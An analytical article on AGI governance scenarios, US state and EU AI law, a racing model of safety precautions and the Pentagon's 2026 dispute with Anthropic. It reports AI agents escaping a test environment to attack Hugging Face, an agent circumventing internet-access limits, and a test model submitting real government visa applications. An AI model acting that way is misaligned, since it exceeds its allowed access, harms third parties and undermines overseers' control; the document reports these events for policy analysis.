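# Private, government-run and stalled AGI development as scenarios for AI governance

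## The three scenarios and what separates them

Private, government-run and stalled development are three scenarios for the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In the private scenario, companies own the leading AI models and decide what to train and release, subject to any rules governments set. In the government-run scenario, one state, or several acting jointly, owns or directs the leading project. In the stalled scenario, the best models improve little for several years, whatever the cause. Policymakers plan with these scenarios because they would have different tools in each. For example, a regulator with powers to inspect companies could use them in the private scenario but might have no authority inside a military laboratory in the government-run one.

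### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary in how much they require. RAND Europe (2025) counts a system as AGI once it matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI more strictly, as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Systems that meet different definitions could arrive decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two median forecasts from the same survey of AI researchers, 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on employers adopting the machines. A legislator who writes "AGI" into a law would have to choose which definition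 to use.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect AGI to be a short stage on the way to superintelligence (often ASI), which is AI far beyond human experts at nearly everything. They reason that anyone with one human-level system could run many copies of it in parallel, around the clock and at faster than human speed.

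Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), written for UK policymakers, defines it relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run of 2024. Governments are interested in compute because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas or code. But compute is only a rough measure of capability. The think tank points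 out that two training runs of similar size can produce quite different gains, depending on the algorithms, the data and how developers divide the compute between initial training and later refinement.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Independent groups run evaluations, as do safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for more of this work outside the companies because public tests become less useful over time. Models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which the scores no longer separate good models from better ones, and test questions end up in training data.

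### Ownership, control and pace

Three questions separate the scenarios: who owns the leading models, who decides what to train and release, and how fast capabilities grow.

Ownership and decision-making usually go together, but not always. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US government that requires AI companies to protect their models against foreign spies, and helps them do it, while chief executives and boards stay in charge of everything else. This is still the private scenario. Soft nationalisation goes further, in that a government gains control through contracts, orders and rules without taking ownership. For many policies, control matters more than ownership, because an official who can forbid a release has much the same power as an official whose ministry owns the model. Ownership still determines who collects the profits and bears the losses.

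The pace of AI progress is logically separate from who owns the best models, since either companies or a state could hold them during a stall. Several authors nonetheless expect pace and ownership to move together. Barnett and Scher think governments will become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight, and find it hard to imagine a future in which they do not. The Centre for Future Generations excluded from its scenarios every combination in which the US and China raced each other with state-backed projects before AI could automate much of AI research. It reasoned that neither government would make AI a security priority without the rapid gains such automation would bring. This reasoning is plausible for a race towards superiority, but it does not cover a government that steps in to rescue a failing company or to lock away a dangerous model that already exists, either of which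 could happen during a stall.

The government-run scenario is split in two because a national project would compete with rival countries, while an international one would try to include them. Barnett and Scher give their "US National Project" two aims: to keep powerful AI from adversaries, chiefly China but also terrorists and hostile states, and to advance American capabilities, probably as far as superintelligence. To succeed, the United States would have to keep a substantial lead, avoid sabotage and war, keep control of the systems it built, and then turn its technical lead into lasting power over other countries. The partners in an international project would instead have to agree on who joins, check that no member runs a separate project in secret, and share what the joint project produces.

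Barnett and Scher also rate the risks of each scenario, and some of these depend on who owns the project. Compared with private development under light regulation, they judge a US project less likely to let terrorists misuse AI (low risk against high) but more likely to lead to war or lock in a bad political order (high risk against middling for both). They rate the risk of losing human control over AI as high in both scenarios. They give no separate rating to an international project. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that the present course is highly likely to end in catastrophe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are slightly more favourable to public ownership. They suggest that a state or an international organisation is more likely than a company to use AI for the general good, provided it has adequate checks and balances. Without those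 checks, they see a risk of global tyranny from any single actor, public or private, that controls a superintelligence.

Governments can also cooperate closely without owning anything together. Pavel and colleagues describe a RAND scenario, "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", in which companies and laboratories in several countries build AGI, the United States and its allies restrict chip exports, and American and European regulators agree on common rules. It counts as the private scenario here because the builders remain separate. In an international scenario, governments would have to jointly own or direct the leading project.

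Barnett and Scher expect a mixture of their scenarios, partly because several of them involve the same measures. For example, a national project and a global halt would both need ways to stop powerful models from spreading. A private period could end in a government takeover, or a national project could admit allies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that the distinction between public and private may fade at high levels of capability, since a company with a very powerful AI could use it to influence its government, and a government with one could take over more of the economy.

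### Three meanings of "stalled"

People use "stalled" for at least three events, and these need not happen together.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish two ways capability growth can halt. In a stall, the AI of 2030 is barely better than today's. In a plateau, models improve a good deal before reaching a bottleneck, by which point they are better than people at many tasks but lack abilities they would need for the rest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a stall unlikely and can imagine one mainly as the result of a global catastrophe, such as a major cyber event. Economic change would continue in either case. Even if models stayed at their 2026 level, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect years of upheaval while firms and public bodies put the existing systems to use, much as factories took time to reorganise around electricity. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor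 to its 2024 set, similarly argues that in a sharp slowdown developers could still gain capability by finding new ways to build AI into products.

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. Sarma and colleagues think another winter remains plausible and name five conditions that could cause one: a technical plateau, compute shortages, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. Several of these have little to do with whether the methods work, so investors short of credit might abandon a technology that was still improving. Companies can also keep spending for a time after progress slows. They do so in "Plateau", the slowest of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, even though the added scale no longer earns back its cost. The largest training runs in that scenario initially grow by a factor of about 2.5 a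 year, compared with 3.5 in the fastest scenario, before growth tails off.

Development can also stall because of a pause, a deliberate halt or slowdown in training or release that a company chooses or a government orders. The most far-reaching version is the global moratorium that Barnett and Scher favour, which would last until researchers could justify starting again, potentially decades later. They also describe a grimmer scenario, the "Threat of Sabotage", in which great powers slow each other's progress without agreeing to a pause, by threatening to wreck any AI project that alarms them.

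The cause of a stall matters because it determines what could restart progress. During a pause, companies keep their knowledge and chips, so governments have to keep inspecting and enforcing for as long as they want the pause to last. New funding could end a winter. A single discovery could end a technical plateau at a time nobody could predict. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat plateau and fast progress as more or less interchangeable for planning because people living through a plateau could not be confident that it would last, unless policy had imposed it.

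### Published scenario sets

Other authors sort the possible futures of AI by different questions. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures with two endings each. The table compares its scheme with five others.

| Set | Scenarios | Decisive question | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2024 | Unpredictable Advanced AI; AI Disrupts the Workforce; AI "Wild West"; Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge; AI Disappoints | No single one: scores from 1 to 5 for capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation | UK policy responses; largely benign futures |
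| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Slow Burn; Open Frontier; Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy; Take-Off | How fast capabilities advance by 2030: slowed, continued or taken off | UK policy responses; likelihoods; a complete halt |
| Centre for Future Generations | Plateau; Big AI; Diplomacy; Arms Race; Take-off | How fast AI improves, and how concentrated its development is | Likelihoods; ownership as a question of its own |
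| Barnett and Scher | Off Switch and Halt; US National Project; Light-Touch; Threat of Sabotage | How governments respond to advanced AI | A stall for technical or financial reasons; most detail on an international project |
| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | Eight, from Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads to Mushroom Cloud Computing | How centralised AGI development is, and which countries gain power from it | Futures in which AGI proves impossible or unimportant; ownership as a question of its own |
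| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | AI Stall; Precarious Precipice; Hypercompetition; Hyperpower; Rogue ASI | How capable and controllable AI is, and how many actors lead | Most moderate futures; ownership, except as a side question |

Barnett and Scher's scenarios come closest to the division into private, government-run and stalled development. Light-Touch is the private scenario, US National Project is the government-run one, and Halt is a pause. They mention an international project only briefly, as a single scientific collaboration that might follow a halt.

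Other scenario sets mostly distinguish their scenarios by how concentrated AI development is, rather than by who owns it. Pavel and colleagues distinguish scenarios with one leading actor from those with several actors racing. The Centre for Future Generations counts a developer as a clear front-runner once it is at least a year ahead, whether it is a company, a government effort or a multilateral consortium. The Government Office for Science has also shifted its focus from ownership to concentration. Its 2024 set included an uncertainty called "Ownership, access, and constraints", which began with who controls the systems. The 2026 set has "Distribution and model access", which begins with how concentrated frontier development is across companies and nations.

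Anyone choosing policies needs to know both how concentrated AGI development is and who owns the developers. Pavel and colleagues argue that governments can influence concentration, for instance through controls on chip exports, and that AI models spread easily because they are mostly software that people can copy. The number of leading developers therefore affects how far dangerous capabilities spread, whoever owns those developers. But a corporate monopoly and a state monopoly can be equally concentrated, and a legislature would deal with them very differently. It could regulate or break up the company, while with a state monopoly it would be trying to restrain its own executive or a foreign one.

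The sets also differ in what causes a slowdown. In the Government Office for Science's "AI Disappoints" and "Slow Burn", progress slows without anyone deliberately slowing it, though improvement never stops altogether. In the scenarios from Barnett and Scher and from Pavel and colleagues, people's actions cause the slowdown. In the RAND set, for example, several actors' development stops in "The Corked Bottle", and war stops it in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". This difference comes from the sets' starting assumptions. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and Barnett and Scher expect extremely capable systems by default, which leaves little room in either set for technical progress to slow on its own. A government that planned only from these two sets would have ideas for enforcing a pause but would be unprepared for a decade of disappointing models.

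### Limits of scenarios as a method

Most of these authors decline to say how likely their scenarios are. The Centre for Future Generations decided against attaching probabilities, the Government Office for Science put them outside the scope of its 2026 report, and Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact, including improbable ones. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was largely drafted by language models under human direction and review, defend this kind of planning. They note that military planners prepare for an attack without waiting for agreement on its odds. This is a sound argument for having a plan, but it is less help to a finance ministry that has to divide a fixed budget between preparing for superintelligence and preparing for a slump.

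Choosing the scenarios also takes a good deal of judgement. For its first set, the Government Office for Science used five axes with two extremes each, giving 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no conditions, or 512 combinations, and narrowed them through discussion, first to about ten narratives. Its researchers thought it plausible that powerful open-weight models (models whose inner parameters anyone can download) would appear without large-scale misuse, but they left that future out because policymakers would learn less from it. The Government Office for Science left out largely favourable futures in 2024, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme ones. The number of grim scenarios in this literature is therefore not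 evidence that grim outcomes are probable.

The choice of experts also matters. Pavel and colleagues conducted 26 interviews, primarily with AI specialists, and warn that their scenarios may therefore lean towards technical factors. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct industry ties from its group of 20 experts. This protected the group from commercial interests but presumably left it with less knowledge of how companies make decisions.

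Both UK sets of scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against them. A minister therefore cannot tell from the scenarios alone whether a given policy would make a bad future less likely. Sarma and colleagues would like forecasters to address that question directly by estimating how the path of AI would change under different investments or diplomatic choices.

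Scenarios also go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science completely rewrote the evidence behind its 2023 work for the 2026 edition but kept nearly the same list of uncertainties. The uncertainties seem to have lasted better than the evidence, which is some reason to compare policies by ownership, control and pace rather than by any one published scenario.

### The position in mid-2026

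In mid-2026 AGI development matched the private scenario and had not stalled. The Government Office for Science reported in June that a few large technology companies dominated frontier development, and it expected the market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030. American policy had shifted from an emphasis on safety to a growth-first approach with little regulation, while China led in open-weight models. Capital spending by the largest technology firms had more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Capabilities were also rising. By February 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, the best models could complete software tasks of around 12 hours about half the time. The Office cautions that this figure comes from one kind of task and does not imply the same independence in other work. Still, the figure fits poorly with the timetable of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau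 scenario, in which AI agents still lose track during long tasks in 2026, though a plateau could yet come later.

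## Private development in the United States, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2026, a handful of American companies built most of the world's leading AI models, and Congress passed no law on how safe those models had to be. The companies worked under their own promises to the White House, their own written policies, a few state laws and general liability law.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first voluntary commitments, agreeing to test their models before release and share information about risks. Apple joined a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a binding federal rule that lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.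 California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that mainly requires disclosure and reporting.

### From training to release

A company planning a frontier model first decides how much computing power to use and what to train the model for. Since January 2025, companies have not had to get approval from any American authority for a training run, or even notify one beforehand.

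The company then trains the model, tests it and often uses it for its own research before any outsider sees it. Little law applies at this stage. The main AI companies have promised the White House that they will monitor their models during training, and SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But each company designs its own monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models under test, or on written instructions to the models themselves.

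Before release, companies usually let outsiders, including CAISI and the UK's AISI, test the model under voluntary agreements. The company again decides for itself whether to release it, and no official can refuse permission. In California the company must publish a report on the model by the day of release, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a missing report, a false statement or a breach of the company's published safety framework. The company writes that framework and can change it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

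The law applies mainly after a model has been released and is already in use. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Anyone harmed can also sue.

### The companies' own frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. It typically sets thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases a model that crosses them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

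Anthropic originally pledged in its policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

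A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless one ends up with the best model and the world is no safer. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when their rivals are close, so a pledge with this exception lapses when outsiders would most want it to hold. A government could not have enforced the original pledge either, because SB 53 can hold a company to its current framework but cannot stop it from adopting a weaker one.

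### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding".

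Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the Accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend) during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or test method, so two companies could comply while meeting quite different standards.

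At a meeting with officials on 3 December, representatives of SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to dates for carrying out the Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by then. The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they add no penalty for inaction.

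Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has 120 days to report, but accounts differ on when that period began. MeriTalk (2026) mentions the deadline together with the Force's creation on 4 October, which would make the report due on 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the first meeting on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would make it due on 12 February.

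At that meeting the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but, as Stan notes, discussed no new laws or rules. It assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, which Hoefer (2026) describes as voluntary in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Clayton has spoken more firmly, saying on 17 October that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. Until Congress or an agency with the right powers acts, he can demand a report from a company, but no AI safety law lets him punish a company that does not provide one.

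### State and European law

States have therefore written most of the binding American rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early but leave the public exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois followed the same approach, and OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), treats the three states' measures as an emerging consensus. California has since added two laws on auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

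| Measure | Date | Main duties or effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| California, SB 813 | Signed 2026 | Creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety and risk |
| California, AB 1405 | Signed 2026 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence |
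| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Recent or pending in June 2026 | Shares the core requirements of the California and New York laws |

None of these laws lets an official stop a release. In November 2026, a panel of experts that Newsom convened recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and letting them limit the use of AI to design AI (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Under the panel's proposals, companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and show that they can switch off their models. Legislators could introduce bills starting on 7 December.

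The European Union already has some of these powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can now also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

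Companies can still release a model in Europe without prior approval, so the Act is not a licensing system. It also applies mainly to models on the European market, which means the Commission has little authority over models that American companies are still testing in the United States, such as the one involved in the most serious incident of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One of the two models being tested had not been released.

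Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Officials who followed the news could therefore have known of the attack by 16 July and of its probable source by 21 July. That is fairly quick, but it depended on Hugging Face noticing the intrusion and on OpenAI choosing to publish what it found.

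Governments had much more trouble learning about the rest. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter from a coalition of state attorneys general demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued in November, alleging that the company had sent his office little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman replied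 that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the suit singled out one of them.

SB 53 may not have required a report. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion into another company's servers that hurts nobody may meet neither condition. Bonta brought his two claims under older doctrines, unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition claim carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Bonta also seeks the surrender of profits and a court order to change how the company tests, and these remedies could matter far more.

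Anthropic had a similar but milder incident. One of its test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form, could not load it, and submitted 20 incomplete applications on the real State Department website between May and August. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported the incident and that the department processed none of the applications. The public learned of it in October. Companies evidently do disclose such incidents, but they decide when to do so.

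### Pauses and the pace of development

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down after July. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved a release planned for October.

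These pauses are evidence that companies can stop despite commercial pressure. But in each case the company decided what to stop, for how long, and whether the repairs were good enough to resume.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on 12 September that the industry needed to slow down together. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Trump said at the end of the month that he would never "stifle" AI. The first step puts a company at little disadvantage to its rivals, whereas the second requires it to slow down in the hope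 that others will too.

### The racing model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

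A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays whenever *s* − *Δ* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or in other words whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore:

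*s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Both teams would prefer the leader to take more care and still win. But if the leader raised its safety level to 0.8, the rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6, and would rather do that than accept an expected payoff of 0.4 from coming second. Halving enmity to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%. Widening the gap to 0.5, with enmity back at 0.5, removes the risk.

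Adding teams can also reduce precautions. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), again up to 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five choose 0.4. If the two teams could see each other's capabilities, the average risk would rise from zero to about 42%, because teams cut their precautions when they know the race is close.

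The model assumes a race with a single finish line, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. It also assumes that all safety work slows development, though customers may prefer a reliable product, and it leaves out courts and regulators. The percentages are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more believable, and it closely fits Anthropic's revised pledge, which made the company's willingness to pause depend on the size of its lead.

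If a regulator enforced a minimum safety level of 0.8 for both teams in the model's first example, the leader would know that the rival could not go below 0.8. It could then exceed the minimum, take almost complete precautions and still win. The risk would fall from 60% to nearly nothing. The leader would not have this assurance if the two companies merely promised each other 0.8.

### The case for private development

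Defenders of private development can point to speed, competition and the dispersal of power. Companies raise money from investors and can change direction within days, as OpenAI did when it stopped its training runs. A public agency would have to secure appropriations and go through procurement. Clayton wants the government to be well informed without "holding people back". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can work if the government and others take part in it.

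Competition between AI companies gives customers a choice and gives rivals a reason to expose each other's failures. It also pushes companies to race, so the case for competition depends on how well rules stop them from taking more risks to get ahead.

Dispersal of power seems to me the strongest of the three on the evidence, because California could sue OpenAI in its own courts four months after the attack.

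A state would find it far harder to sue a classified federal laboratory than a private company, or to learn that anything had gone wrong there. Barnett and Scher's ratings for political lock-in are consistent with this. However, private development is dispersed among only about five frontier companies.

### Policy priorities and OpenAI's blueprint

The events of 2026 suggest four priorities for a government that leaves development in private hands: incident reporting, audits, liability and an enforceable release rule. OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, touches on all four. It would turn the provisions that the state laws share into federal law, make CAISI permanent and then override state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) marks up the blueprint and asks what it would take to make each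 provision work.

Incident reporting comes first because officials can't respond to events they haven't heard about. OpenAI proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Six weeks later, its own agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. A reporting duty limited to deployed models could have missed both that attack and Anthropic's visa applications. A useful law would cover testing and internal use, and would clearly define what triggers a report. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Regulators may want full details of capabilities, but according to the racing model, publishing exactly how close rivals are could push them to cut corners.

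OpenAI wants large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, and Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Newsom's panel suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Khan raises the simpler possibility of government officials doing the audits themselves, since governments use private assessors when there are too many firms to inspect, and there are only about five frontier developers. Government audits would be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, although the government would have to compete with the developers for staff.

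Liability matters because it is the only form of pressure that does not depend on an official spotting the danger in advance. Clayton holds that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. OpenAI similarly rejects "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard, because the blueprint does not say how careful a company must be, who may sue, or whether following the federal rules would count as a defence. Bonta's reliance on public nuisance law shows the problem with leaving those questions open. Damages are also of little use after a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

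The blueprint is weakest in its release rule. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI, once it has the capacity, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that the rule would constrain companies least when the agency was most overloaded, and proposes a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's design avoids giving one government office a veto over a whole technology, which is an advantage to anyone worried about concentrated power. In terms of the racing model, however, it sets no floor, because a company could publish a response to a bad evaluation and release the model anyway. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation, in which the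 government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

Even a strict release rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened before release. OpenAI has proposed periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, which would partly close this gap. The shutdown power that Newsom's panel recommended would go further, because an official could use it at any stage.

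Khan's most practical objection is that Congress can override state law in a single vote, whereas CAISI would need years to develop its tests, and in between neither system would work. OpenAI does write that states should give way only once the federal framework is "in place", but that could mean enacted or operating, and Congress would have to specify which in the statute. The safest version would keep each state duty in force until a federal body could perform the same function.

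Any of these measures would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expected at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, but overriding a veto takes 67, along with 290 in the House. He sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps shutdown powers could win majorities that large, but a full licensing system looks much less likely to.

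## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government both buys from AI companies and regulates them. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the administration barred it from defence work. Officials relied on laws Congress had written for other purposes, so the dispute helps show how much control a government can have over an AI company it does not own.

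### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms covering the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human choosing the target. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

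That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later noted that these threats contradicted each other,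 because using the DPA would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

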